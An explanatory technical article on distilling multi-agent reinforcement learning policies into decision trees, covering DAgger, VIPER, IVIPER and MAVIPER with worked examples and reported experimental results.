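# Distilling multi-agent reinforcement learning policies into decision trees and programs

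## Copying a neural policy into a decision tree

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in an environment, by trial and error. The agent collects rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Its policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as the controllers of neighbouring traffic lights, learn together in one environment. Their policies are usually neural networks with thousands to millions of parameters, and a person who inspects these networks cannot tell what an agent will do next or why.

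Distillation means training a simpler model, called the surrogate, to reproduce the behaviour of a trained network, called the expert. The surrogates here are decision trees and short programs, one for each agent. A person could in principle work through a surrogate by hand to predict the agent's next action, a property known as simulatability. The main tree methods for teams build on two single-agent algorithms, DAgger and VIPER.

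### Teams as Markov games

A team is usually modeled as a Markov game. As *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes it, N agents share an environment that is in some state s at each step. Each agent i has a policy π_i that picks an action a_i using only a private observation o_i, a list of numbers that correlate with the state. All agents act at once, and the state and the joint action (a_1, ..., a_N) determine the probabilities of the next state. Rewards may differ between agents. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) uses a team version in which each team receives one reward, which depends on the state and the actions of all its members. The return is the total reward over an episode, often with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

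Cooperative Navigation is a common test environment. Three agents moving on a plane have 25 steps to get an agent near each of three landmarks without colliding. Whether an agent should head for its closest landmark depends on where the other two are going.

The value V(s) is the agents' expected return from state s if they all follow their policies. The Q-value Q(s, a_1, ..., a_N) is their expected return if they first take actions a_1, ..., a_N in state s and then follow their policies.

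Training a team is difficult because, from each agent's point of view, the environment keeps changing as its teammates learn. Centralised training with decentralised execution addresses this by giving each agent extra information during training only. A second network, the centralised critic, receives the observations and actions of all the agents and estimates Q-values. The policy network still receives only the agent's own observation, so the agents can act separately once training ends. MADDPG, the algorithm used to train Milani and colleagues' experts, works this way.

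The critic is then no longer needed for ordinary use, but it is worth keeping for distillation because it estimates how much each action matters in each situation. The surrogate cannot use the critic when it acts, however, because a tree for agent i may test only what is in o_i.

### Trees and programs as policies

A decision tree maps an observation to an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each internal node compares one feature of the observation with a fixed threshold and sends the observation left or right, and the leaf at the end of the path gives the action. The standard algorithm, CART, builds a tree from labelled examples by finding the feature and threshold that best separate the examples by label, splitting them there, and repeating the search in each resulting group until it reaches a limit such as a maximum depth.

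Milani and colleagues print a tree of depth two for Cooperative Navigation. At that depth an agent reaches its action after at most two comparisons, and the whole policy fits into three tests and four leaves. According to Milani and colleagues, the tree captures the expert's behaviour of going to one of the landmarks. An invented tree of the same shape shows how so little can be enough. Let x and y be the landmark's horizontal and vertical distance from the agent:

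- If x ≤ 0 (the landmark is to the left), move down when y ≤ −0.3 and left otherwise.
- If x > 0, move right when y ≤ 0.3 and up otherwise.

These rules bring the agent close to the landmark from any starting point, which anyone can check by hand. But the invented tree does not test the teammates' positions. Chen and colleagues argue that trees this shallow cannot represent the best policy for Cooperative Navigation, since an agent must account for the other agents as well as the landmarks. In their experiments, trees of depth four did better than trees of depth two or three.

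A programmatic policy is a short program in a small language that the designer defines beforehand. The language contains conditions, comparisons, and perhaps some arithmetic or a few functions that detect useful features. A search procedure looks through the programs that the language allows for one that reproduces the expert's choices. A decision tree is a special case, made of nested if-statements that each compare one number with a constant. A richer language can express "go to the landmark that no teammate is closer to" in one line, where a tree would need separate branches for many arrangements of agents. However, the designer has to choose a suitable language, and the search gets harder as the language grows.

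### Why recorded play is not enough

One way to make a surrogate is to record the expert for many episodes and fit a tree that predicts the expert's action from each observation. This goes wrong because ordinary supervised learning assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, while a policy's own actions determine what it observes next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

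Suppose the copy errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert visits, an episode lasts T steps, and each step can lose at most 1 unit of reward. After its first mistake, the copy may be in a situation the expert never visited, for which it has no examples, and it may then go wrong at every remaining step. There are T chances, each with probability ε, of losing up to T units, so the extra loss can reach T²ε. With 25 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, the copy would make an average of 0.25 mistakes per episode if errors did not compound, but the bound on the extra loss is 6.25 units. In some problems, the loss does grow with the square of T.

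Ross and colleagues saw the effect in two video games. In a kart-racing game, a controller that learned from a human driver's recorded laps kept falling off the track. More laps did not help, because nearly all of them were alike and none showed a recovery from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning algorithm that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. Its copy often got stuck against obstacles because it had no examples of how to get out.

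Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert plays first, and a first copy learns from that play. Then the copy plays, and the algorithm records which action the expert would have taken in every situation the copy reaches. These new examples join the old ones, a new copy learns from the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. The data therefore include situations that the copy's mistakes produce, each with the expert's correction. An optional setting lets the expert take some of the actions in early rounds, when the copy is still bad. In the kart game, after 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger had produced a controller that never fell off the track.

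The new bound on the extra cost is uTε_N, plus a constant. Here ε_N is the average error of the best permitted policy over all the data collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T, but if a single wrong action ruins the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than before. If the permitted policies are trees of depth two, ε_N may stay large however much data the algorithm gathers.

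The same drift occurs in teams of trees. Chen and colleagues fitted trees of depth four to recorded expert play for the traffic lights on one road corridor in Cologne and one in Ingolstadt. Average queues were about 19 and 23 under the neural experts, but about 138 and 169 under the trees. Trees trained with DAgger-type methods kept average queues under 30 in both places. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of drift, because the poor trees were also trained without the example weighting introduced by VIPER.

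### VIPER: putting the mistakes that matter first

DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. A large network can live with that, since it can match the expert almost everywhere. A small tree has to get some situations wrong, and it matters a great deal which ones. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore use the expert's Q-values to decide where the tree should be accurate. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats the first four of these steps for a set number of rounds:

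1. Run the current tree for some episodes and record the states it reaches. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the expert plays.
2. Label each recorded state with the action the expert would take there, and add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from all the data, choosing each state with probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a), the expert's value for the state minus the Q-value of the worst action available there.
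4. Fit a new tree to that training set with CART.
5. After the last round, test the trees from all the rounds and keep the best.

Some made-up numbers show what the weight in the third step does. In open space, an agent's Q-values might be 10.0 for moving right, 9.8 for moving up and 9.6 for moving left. The expert moves right, so V is 10.0 and the weight is 10.0 − 9.6 = 0.4. Just before a collision, they might be 10.0 for swerving, 7.0 for stopping and 2.0 for carrying on, which gives a weight of 10.0 − 2.0 = 8.0. VIPER therefore draws the second state twenty times as often as the first. If the tree has room for only one more test, CART will probably use it to avoid the collision.

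VIPER's weights are larger than the true loss for some errors. A tree that stops instead of swerving loses 3.0, but VIPER still weights the state at 8.0, the gap to the worst action. VIPER deliberately uses this gap because it depends only on the expert, while the true loss depends on which wrong action the tree chooses, which is unknown until the tree is built. VIPER can therefore compute all the weights in advance and use CART unmodified. When the expert's training method doesn't produce a Q-function, Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability that the expert gives to each action.

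The mathematical case for weighting starts from the true loss at each step, which is V(s) minus the Q-value of the surrogate's action. The average of this loss over the states the surrogate visits, multiplied by T, equals the expert's expected return minus the surrogate's. Weighting each error by the loss of the worst action gives an upper bound on this difference, so reducing the weighted errors lowers the bound. Bastani and colleagues use this to prove a performance bound for a version of the algorithm with a convex loss function. Decision trees do not have a convex loss, so the proof does not cover VIPER, which is a heuristic based on the same idea.

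They also construct a case in which counting disagreements picks the wrong policy. In a corridor, the expert walks left and, just before the end, turns down to a prize worth T. A prize at the right-hand end is worth T − α, with α between 0 and 1. One candidate surrogate always goes left and the other always goes right. With T at 30 and α at 0.5, "always left" disagrees with the expert at a single state, about one step in 30 by the paper's count. But that is the state where the expert turns down, so the policy misses the prize and earns nothing. "Always right" disagrees nearly everywhere and earns 29.5 out of a possible 30.

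On Atari Pong, the weighting allowed much smaller trees. Bastani and colleagues gave the trees a few numbers describing the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. To match the expert's perfect score of 21, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes, and DAgger needed 7,967. To score 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459. On a version of cart-pole, where the controller has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, a three-node tree with one test and two leaves was enough.

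How small the tree can be depends as much on the expert as on the algorithm. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the extracted tree had 9,757 nodes and still earned slightly less reward than the network (4,014 against 4,189). *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), a paper on training trees directly, notes that when a tree approximates the expert badly, the extracted policy performs badly too. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that VIPER also doesn't find the smallest tree for a given level of performance. CART chooses one split at a time and never revises an earlier one.

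### Four yardsticks

Fidelity is the share of situations in which the surrogate picks the same action as the expert. It depends on which policy's episodes the situations come from. A tree can agree with the expert in 99 per cent of the situations in the expert's own episodes, but far less often in the situations that the tree's mistakes lead to. High fidelity also does not guarantee a high return. In the corridor, "always left" has a fidelity of about 97 per cent and a return of zero.

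The return gap, which is the expert team's expected return minus the surrogate team's, measures the damage directly. In the corridor, it is 30 for "always left" and 0.5 for "always right". The gap depends on the scale of the rewards, so it is hard to compare across environments.

For teams, Milani and colleagues use two ratios. The individual performance ratio is the team's performance when one agent uses its tree and all the others remain experts, divided by its performance when everyone is an expert. The joint performance ratio has the same denominator, but its numerator is the team's performance when every agent in the team uses its tree and any opponents remain experts. The two ratios can differ greatly. For example, suppose two agents must cover two landmarks, and each agent's tree always goes to the left one. Either tree performs perfectly when paired with an expert that takes whichever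 landmark is free, so its individual ratio is 1. When both agents use their trees, they both go left, so the joint ratio is 0 if only full coverage counts as success.

Either ratio can exceed 1 because, as Milani and colleagues explain, the ratios compare how well the two policies perform in the environment, not how similar they are. The expert is an imperfect trained network, so a surrogate that departs from it may do better. VIPER also selects whichever of its many trees performs best in testing, rather than the one most like the expert. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on the Ingolstadt corridor, trees trained by their own method with its full budget of simulated episodes left an average queue of 19.8, against the expert's 23.0, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap. Shorter queues are better, so the ratio is the expert's queue divided by the trees', or about 1.16.

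Dividing the trees' return by the experts' return can also mislead when returns are negative. If the experts score −100 and the trees score −120, the ratio is 1.2 even though the trees did worse. The return gap, which is the experts' return minus the trees', is 20 and correctly shows the loss in performance.

### Explaining a network or replacing it

A surrogate tree can either explain a network or replace it, and the purpose determines which metric matters. If the network remains in use and the tree explains it, fidelity matters, because the explanation is false wherever the two disagree. Even a tree that outperforms the network has then failed as a description of it. If the tree replaces the network, anyone reading the tree is reading the policy itself, so return matters and fidelity is at most a means to it.

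VIPER has been used both to explain neural policies and to replace them, so papers classify it differently. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* groups it with methods that explain an existing agent. Milani and colleagues acknowledge that others see it as a tool for explaining trained networks, but they measure how well their trees perform because they intend to deploy the trees instead of the expert networks. Chen and colleagues also want to replace the networks, and they cite as one advantage of trees that human experts or automated tools can check and constrain the branching rules.

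An experiment by Bastani and colleagues shows that a tree's value depends on whether it is meant to play the game or to explain the network. They extracted a tree of 31 nodes for a simplified Pong and used a program to search for any starting position from which the tree would lose. The program found one. When the ball was near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss. They traced the fault to a region where the tree chose a plainly bad action, added one node at the top to override it, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. The repair fully succeeds if the tree is meant to play the game. But the original tree would have misled anyone using it to explain the network, because the network did not have this fault. The proof also does not apply to the network, and Bastani and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the network has other faults.

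When a tree only explains one agent, that agent and its teammates are all still networks, so the individual ratio is a reasonable test of the tree. Replacing the whole team with trees adds a further difficulty, because each tree faces situations created by the other trees' mistakes. Chen and colleagues warn that competent teammates are then no longer guaranteed. Of the two earliest extensions of VIPER to teams, IVIPER trains each tree among expert teammates, and MAVIPER trains the trees together.

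## IVIPER: one tree per agent, with expert teammates

IVIPER runs VIPER separately for each agent to distill that agent's neural policy into a decision tree. While IVIPER builds one agent's tree, the neural experts control all the other agents. Milani and colleagues chose this simple design because single-agent learning algorithms had often worked well in multi-agent problems.

### How the algorithm works

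IVIPER starts from a trained expert and a Q-function for every agent. The user sets a number of rounds, M, and a number of rollouts (simulated episodes) per round, K. For each agent i, the algorithm then takes these steps:

1. Create an empty dataset D_i. No tree exists yet, so the expert plays agent i's part in the first round.
2. Run K rollouts in which agent i follows its latest tree and every other agent follows its expert.
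3. At each step of a rollout, record the observations of all the agents, written x, and the action that each agent's expert would take. Add these records to D_i.
4. Draw a training set from D_i, choosing each record with probability proportional to a weight w_i(x).
5. Fit a tree that predicts the action of agent i's expert from agent i's own observation, o_i. Go back to step 2 until there are M trees.
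6. Test each of the M trees alongside expert teammates and keep the best one.

IVIPER builds each agent's tree independently, so a user can build all the trees in parallel. But the final trees never act together before the algorithm returns them. IVIPER picks each tree separately for how well it plays with experts, so agent 1's tree may come from round 40 and agent 2's from round 90.

The records also contain the other agents' observations and expert actions, because the weight comes from the centralised critic, which takes them as inputs. Some training methods instead give each agent a Q-function that depends only on its own observation and action, in which case IVIPER stores only those. The other agents still follow their experts in the rollouts.

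With a centralised critic, the weight is

w_i(x) = V_i(x) − min Q_i(x, a_i, a*_−i),

where a*_−i stands for the actions that the other agents' experts would take in x, and the minimum runs over agent i's own actions a_i. The weight is therefore the return lost if agent i makes the worst possible choice while everyone else acts as an expert. This is cheap to compute. If three agents have five actions each, the critic has to evaluate five possibilities, not the 125 combinations of all three agents' actions.

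An example with invented numbers shows what the weight leaves out. Two agents approach a crossing. Agent 2's expert always gives way, and agent 1's expert slows down as a precaution. As long as agent 2 gives way, agent 1's Q-values are 10.0 for slowing down, 9.8 for carrying on and 9.5 for turning back. The weight is only 0.5, so a small tree for agent 1 will probably not include a test for this situation. Now suppose that agent 2's tree is too small to include the rule about giving way. Agent 1's Q-values become 8.0 for slowing down, 7.0 for turning back and 1.0 for carrying on. Carrying on is now 7.0 worse than slowing down, instead of 0.2 worse, but IVIPER never computes this larger difference.

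Even those second Q-values would be too optimistic for a team of trees, because they give the return if every agent follows its expert from the next step onwards.

### A team problem turned into a single-agent one

If the teammates are fixed experts, their actions depend only on the current state, so the next state depends only on the current state and agent i's action. Agent i then faces a single-agent problem. Milani and colleagues describe IVIPER this way, with the other agents as part of the environment.

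The teammates' policies also stay fixed, whereas in MADDPG they change as the agents learn. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) explains that MADDPG's centralised critic helps because, once the agents' actions are known, the probabilities of the next state don't depend on the policies that chose them.

Bastani and colleagues' argument for VIPER's weights then carries over to a team in which one agent uses a tree and the others remain experts. If the tree makes few heavily weighted errors, the team cannot lose much return. The argument does not limit the team's loss when a second agent also switches to its tree.

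Milani and colleagues say the single-agent approach works well when people want a readable policy for one agent and the other agents will not change, or when the agents do not need to coordinate. Milani and colleagues warn that when coordination is needed, IVIPER does not reliably capture it, because it builds each tree without considering what the other trees will learn. They add that the problem is most apparent when the trees have to be shallow, as they must be to stay readable.

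### The experiments

Milani and colleagues tested IVIPER and MAVIPER in three of the simulated worlds that Lowe and colleagues used for MADDPG. In all three, agents move in two dimensions for 25 steps.

- **Physical Deception** has two targets, two defenders and one adversary. The defenders know which target is the real one, and the adversary does not. The defenders succeed if they cover both targets at the same time, which gives the adversary no clue. The adversary succeeds if it reaches the real target during the episode.
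- **Cooperative Navigation** has three agents and three landmarks. The main measure adds up the distances from each landmark to its closest agent, so lower is better.
- **Predator-prey** has two slower predators chasing two faster prey around two large obstacles. The main measure is the number of collisions between predators and prey. For most positions, the agents learn only the direction, such as left or right, and not the distance. Each agent's observation has 22 or 24 features, depending on its role.

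Milani and colleagues trained the experts with MADDPG and limited the trees to a depth of two, four or six, which allows up to 3, 15 or 63 tests. They ran each tree-building method ten times with different random seeds and tested the resulting policies over 100 episodes. They did not retrain the experts between runs, so the confidence intervals show how much the copies vary, but not how much results would vary with different experts.

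IVIPER ran for 50 rounds of 50 rollouts in Physical Deception, 100 rounds of 50 in Cooperative Navigation and 100 rounds of 100 in Predator-prey. At 25 steps per rollout, this produced 62,500 to 250,000 recorded situations per agent.

Milani and colleagues compared IVIPER with two baselines, Imitation DT and Fitted Q-Iteration. Imitation DT fits each tree to recorded expert play, without running the tree to collect more data or weighting the samples. Fitted Q-Iteration repeatedly fits a tree to estimate Q-values, without copying the expert, and then takes the action with the highest estimate. It sorted each feature into ten ranges, and they acknowledge that better-chosen ranges might improve its results, so beating it is weak evidence for IVIPER.

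### One tree among experts

This table shows how single IVIPER trees did on the main measures. The ratios in it are individual performance ratios.

| Agent with the tree | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | Better than both baselines | Better than both baselines | Better than both baselines; ratio above 0.75 |
| Adversary | Similar to Imitation DT | Similar to Imitation DT; ratio about 0.69 | Similar to Imitation DT; ratio not above 0.75 |
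| Cooperative Navigation agent | All methods similar | All methods similar | All methods similar; ratio above 0.75 |
| Prey | Short of near-expert level | Better than both baselines | Better than both baselines; ratio above 0.75 |
| Predator | All methods similar | All methods similar | All methods similar; ratio above 0.75 |

At depth six, a single IVIPER tree kept more than 75 per cent of the expert's performance everywhere except in the adversary's role, and more than 90 per cent in some settings. Milani and colleagues put the loss at around 20 per cent or less, although keeping 75 per cent would mean a loss of 25 per cent.

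The exception is probably weak evidence about IVIPER's design. MAVIPER's adversary passed 0.75 at depth six, but Milani and colleagues point out that IVIPER and MAVIPER are the same for a team of one. The difference could come from chance or from the settings, since MAVIPER was allowed up to 100 rounds in this environment and IVIPER only 50.

The adversary's ratio is more likely low because its expert does something that small trees fail to reproduce. Against expert defenders, IVIPER's depth-four adversary reached the real target in 43 per cent of episodes, while the expert adversary reached it in 62 per cent. No tree adversary exceeded about 50 per cent against any defenders. Milani and colleagues infer that the expert can sometimes identify the real target from the defenders' behaviour, and that a tree may need to be more complex to do the same.

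The effect of depth is clearest for the prey. At depth two, only MAVIPER's prey came close to the expert. A tree of that depth has at most three tests, so it can use at most three of the 22 or 24 features. IVIPER's prey caught up at depth four. For the predators, no method did clearly better than the others at any depth, and Milani and colleagues suspect that the environment is too complex for a tree to replace even one predator easily.

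The similar scores in Cooperative Navigation are less informative. Lowe and colleagues had found that this task does not sharply separate good agents from bad ones. In their two-agent version, MADDPG agents got only slightly closer to the landmarks than agents trained by a weaker method, but collided almost half as often. Milani and colleagues mainly measured distance, ignoring collisions. When they used the reward instead, which penalises collisions, a single IVIPER tree still did about as well as Imitation DT at depths four and six.

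In Physical Deception, IVIPER's defenders had the better success rate at every depth, but their reward was clearly higher than both baselines' only at depth two. At depth six, Imitation DT earned the highest reward. The success rate is the better test of coordination because the defenders' reward also depends on how well the adversary plays, as Milani and colleagues explain. The reward also counts only the defender closest to the real target, as Lowe and colleagues describe it, so a pair can score well while leaving the other target open.

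### Why good copies can make a bad team

All these ratios come from tests in which the tree's teammates were experts. Chen and colleagues attribute IVIPER's loss of performance to a lack of coordination between its trees, and this loss can be large. Against the expert adversary in Physical Deception, two expert defenders succeeded in 90 per cent of episodes, while two IVIPER defenders of depth four succeeded in 32 per cent.

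For example, suppose two agents must cover two targets, and each chooses left or right once. The experts always choose different targets. Each agent's tree chooses the same target as its expert in 90 per cent of states and the wrong one in the other 10 per cent.

If the errors fall in different states, only agent 1 errs in 10 per cent of states and only agent 2 errs in another 10 per cent. Both agents go to the same target in each of these states, so the team fails in 20 per cent of states. If the errors fall in the same states, the agents swap targets. Both targets are still covered, so the team never fails. If the errors are independent, the team fails in the 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of states where exactly one agent errs.

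| Where the errors fall | Success of one tree with an expert | Both trees match their experts | Success of two trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| In different states | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Independently | 90% | 81% | 82% |
| In the same states | 90% | 90% | 100% |

The individual test gives 90 per cent in every row, so it does not distinguish these teams. The teams differ in how their agents' errors overlap, which IVIPER does not control because it collects the data, computes the weights and selects the tree separately for each agent.

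The same reasoning gives limits for larger teams. Suppose there are n agents, and each tree has fidelity f and so disagrees with its expert in a share 1 − f of states. The team matches the expert team fully only where no tree disagrees. If the trees' errors never overlap, they take up n(1 − f) of the states, or all of them if that number exceeds 1. If the errors coincide completely, they take up only 1 − f. The share of states with full agreement, A, therefore satisfies

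max(0, 1 − n(1 − f)) ≤ A ≤ f.

With three agents at 90 per cent fidelity, full agreement lies between 70 and 90 per cent, and independent errors would give f³, or about 73 per cent. With ten such agents, the range is 0 to 90 per cent, and independent errors would give about 35 per cent. To guarantee full agreement in 90 per cent of states, ten agents would each need 99 per cent fidelity. If fidelities differ, the upper limit is the lowest fidelity, and the lower limit is 1 minus the sum of the disagreement rates, or zero if that is negative.

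In the last row of the table, the trees succeed in all states even though they match the experts in only 90 per cent of them. This depends on there being only two targets. With three agents and three landmarks, all three trees can err in the same state and still leave a landmark uncovered. Many disagreements do no harm, however, such as when an agent takes a slightly different route to the same landmark.

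In *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2026) study a related failure in neural policies. They distil a central policy, which chooses actions for the whole team, into separate policies that each use only local information. In the two-target task, a good plan sends agent 1 left and agent 2 right, or the reverse. If the central policy chooses between these two plans using information that the separate agents lack, the agents cannot reliably settle on the same plan. If each agent tossed a coin to choose a target, the team would fail half the time, even though each agent's choice would fit one of the good plans. Lee and colleagues also test a variant in which all agents receive the same random signal, so they can pick the same plan without communicating.

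IVIPER's experts already act on their own observations, so a large enough tree would have all the information it needs. A shallow tree may still be too small to include the test that distinguishes the two plans, leaving its agent much as if it lacked that information.

The limits on agreement also require all the fidelities to come from the same set of situations, but a team of IVIPER trees does not visit the same situations as one tree among experts. If agent 2's tree goes to the wrong landmark, agent 1 may face an arrangement that never occurred in its training rollouts, and its fidelity there could be far below 90 per cent.

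*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proves that good imitation guarantees little in such situations. It constructs a game in which the copy behaves exactly like the expert in every state the expert team visits. One agent then departs from the plan and takes the team to a state the expert never reached, where the copy may act badly. The paper measures regret, the most that any agent could gain by departing from the plan. The copy's regret can exceed the expert's by an amount proportional to the episode's length, however much expert play is recorded.

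Tang and colleagues consider agents that depart from the plan for their own benefit, whereas a tree departs from it by mistake, but the same data are missing in both cases. IVIPER's rollouts include the states that result from agent i's own mistakes, but not those that result from its teammates' mistakes. Tang and colleagues show that the problem becomes manageable if the learner can query the expert in the states that departures lead to. A neural expert can label any state, so an algorithm can collect the missing examples by having the other agents use their trees during the rollouts as well.

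## MAVIPER: trees grown together

MAVIPER grows the trees for a whole team at the same time. It runs the trees together in the rollouts, and it tests and selects complete teams. Milani and colleagues published it with IVIPER in 2022 at ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference.

### How the algorithm works

MAVIPER starts from the same inputs as IVIPER. Each of its M rounds has five steps:

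1. Run K rollouts in which every agent follows its latest tree. In the first round there are no trees yet, so the experts play.
2. Record and label the situations as IVIPER does, but in one dataset, D, which the whole team shares.
3. For each agent i, draw a training set D_i from D, choosing each record with probability proportional to agent i's weight for it.
4. Grow the trees one level at a time, in turn. Every agent's tree gets its first level before any tree gets its second.
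5. Before adding a level to agent i's tree, predict what each agent's finished tree would do in every record in D_i. Remove the records in which too few agents would match their experts, and choose the new splits using the rest.

After M rounds, MAVIPER tests the M teams and returns the best one. All the trees in that team come from the same round, so they have already played together.

Because the teammates also use their trees, the rollouts include the situations that their mistakes create, which IVIPER's rollouts lack.

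The prediction in step 5 is difficult because the other trees are unfinished too. To predict agent j's action in a record, MAVIPER follows j's partial tree down to the leaf that the record reaches, then fits an ordinary decision tree to all the training records at that leaf. This projected tree stands in for the part of j's tree that has not been grown yet, and its output is the prediction. The software stores and reuses the projected trees instead of fitting a new one for every record. Milani and colleagues explain that growing the trees evenly avoids biasing the result towards any one tree.

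### What removing records achieves

A shallow tree has few splits, and MAVIPER is meant to use them where they help the team. It removes records that too few of the team's agents would get right, because one agent's correct action may help little if its teammates act wrongly. In the experiments, a record stayed only if at least N − 1 of the team's N agents would get it right.

Suppose three agents must cover three landmarks, and agent 1's tree has room for one more split. Split A would correct agent 1's action in 300 records, but both teammates would act wrongly in 250 of them. Split B would correct agent 1's action in only 200 records, but both teammates would act correctly in all of them. Split A would improve agent 1's accuracy more. However, MAVIPER first removes the records in which both teammates would fail, which leaves A with 50 corrections and B with 200, so it selects B. The whole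 team then acts like the experts in 200 more records instead of 50.

The removal should also affect how the agents' errors overlap. With two agents, N − 1 is 1, so MAVIPER removes only the records that both trees would get wrong. Neither tree then uses splits on those records, so more of the two agents' errors should fall in the same situations, which was the favourable case in the earlier two-target example. This is an inference from the algorithm's design, since Milani and colleagues report team performance but not error overlap.

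The rule's weakness is that it counts agents but doesn't account for how much their actions matter. If both trees would get a record wrong, the rule discards it whether the two agents are about to collide or the situation is harmless. A discarded record can return later, because MAVIPER draws new training sets from D in every round.

### A weight that allows for teammates' mistakes

IVIPER's weight measures how much agent i could lose by acting badly while everyone else acts as an expert. MAVIPER averages this loss over the actions that the other agents might take:

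w_i(x) = E[ Q_i(x, a*_i, a_−i) − min Q_i(x, a_i, a_−i) ].

Here a*_i is the action of agent i's expert, the minimum runs over agent i's actions a_i, and the average E runs over the joint actions a_−i of the other agents.

In the earlier example of two agents at a crossing, if agent 2 gives way, agent 1's worst action is worth 0.5 less than slowing down, and IVIPER uses this figure as the weight. If agent 2 drives on, the worst action is worth 7.0 less. If agent 2 has only these two actions and they count equally, MAVIPER's weight is (0.5 + 7.0) / 2 = 3.75. MAVIPER therefore draws the record 7.5 times as often, relative to other records, as it would with IVIPER's weight, and agent 1's small tree is much more likely to include a test for the crossing.

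One drawback of the average is that it includes actions no sensible teammate would take, as well as the mistakes the trees are likely to make. It also takes more computation than IVIPER's weight, because the critic has to evaluate every combination of the agents' actions. The Q-values still estimate returns with all agents following their experts from the next step onwards, so the weight accounts for one bad move by a teammate but not repeated ones.

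When teams oppose each other, MAVIPER trains each team's trees jointly and predicts only the actions of teammates. The weight becomes

w_i(x) = E[ Q_i(x, a*_i, a_−Z) − min Q_i(x, a_i, a_−Z) ],

where Z is agent i's team and the average runs over the joint actions a_−Z of everyone outside it. This favours situations in which agent i's choice matters across many possible moves by the opponents. The formula leaves out the teammates' actions, so it does not settle whether they follow their experts. Nor does it reduce to the first formula when there are no opponents, because it then has nothing to average over. Anyone reimplementing the method would have to check the published code on this point.

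### How whole teams of trees performed

Milani and colleagues tested MAVIPER in the same three environments as IVIPER, with up to 100 rounds of 50 rollouts in each. They ended a run early if performance stopped improving noticeably. This table compares MAVIPER's joint performance ratios with IVIPER's.

| Team using trees | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders (Physical Deception) | MAVIPER better | MAVIPER better | MAVIPER better |
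| Cooperative Navigation team | MAVIPER better | MAVIPER better | MAVIPER better |
| Predators | No significant advantage | MAVIPER better | No significant advantage |
| Prey | MAVIPER better | No significant advantage | No significant advantage |

The paper shows the ratios as bar charts, but it also reports the underlying performance of depth-four trees in two of the environments. The next table shows each team's performance against expert opponents, with the joint ratio in brackets. For the prey, fewer collisions are better, so the ratio is the experts' figure divided by the trees' figure.

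| Team, depth 4 | Experts | MAVIPER | IVIPER | Imitation DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders: success rate | 90% | 76% (0.84) | 32% (0.36) | 26% (0.29) |
| Predators: collisions per episode | 2.54 | 1.37 (0.54) | 0.88 (0.35) | 0.61 (0.24) |
| Prey: collisions per episode | 2.54 | 2.78 (0.91) | 3.36 (0.76) | 5.82 (0.44) |

The defenders show by far the largest gain. MAVIPER's pair lost about a sixth of the experts' success rate, while IVIPER's pair lost almost two thirds.

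Cooperative Navigation gives the clearest evidence that MAVIPER's gain comes from coordination. All the methods did about equally well when a single tree played with expert teammates, but when every agent on the team was a tree, MAVIPER beat the others at every depth. IVIPER's teams were no better than Imitation DT's at depths four and six, so weighting the training examples and running each tree among experts brought no measurable gain at those depths.

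In Predator-prey, MAVIPER had a significant advantage over IVIPER in only two of six settings. Milani and colleagues say that the prey do not need much coordination, which would leave joint training little to improve. The predators do need to coordinate, but MAVIPER's pair still made little more than half as many catches as the experts. Milani and colleagues note that a small tree can hardly capture the right behaviour in an environment with so many features.

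MAVIPER's advantage also depends on the measure. When Milani and colleagues compared rewards instead of success rates, the defenders from MAVIPER, IVIPER and Imitation DT did about equally well with trees of depth six. Chen and colleagues later re-ran MAVIPER and IVIPER at depth four and again found a clear gain in Cooperative Navigation, but no substantial gain in the defenders' reward.

### Why the defenders improved

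Milani and colleagues measured how important each feature was in the defenders' depth-four trees from five of the ten runs. MAVIPER's two defenders usually relied on different targets. Defender 1 mostly used its position relative to target 2, and defender 2 mostly used its position relative to target 1. Both of IVIPER's defenders mostly used their position relative to the real target.

This would explain why IVIPER's defenders do badly together, because two trees that both track the real target will often leave the other target open. Two defenders near the same target also make it easier for the adversary to guess which target is real. A fixed division of the targets avoids both problems and may need fewer tests, since neither defender has to work out where the other is going. Milani and colleagues hypothesize that the division explains part of the gain. Feature importance shows which measurements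 a tree uses, but it doesn't show whether using them caused the team to succeed.

They also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, on the depth-four defenders. One variant left out the predictions of other agents' actions, and another kept them but used IVIPER's weights. The full algorithm did better than either variant, especially in the joint ratio, so both components contributed. Both variants still collected data with whole teams of trees and selected whole teams at the end, so the ablation does not show how much of the gain comes from those two simpler changes. It also covers only one team in one environment, the team that gained most from MAVIPER.

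### Facing different opponents

A team may do well against the expert opponents and badly against others. Milani and colleagues therefore tested each depth-four team against five sets of opponents: the neural experts and the trees from each of the four tree-building methods. The table gives the averages over the five sets.

| Team | MAVIPER | IVIPER | Imitation DT | Fitted Q-Iteration | Neural experts |
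|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders: success rate | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
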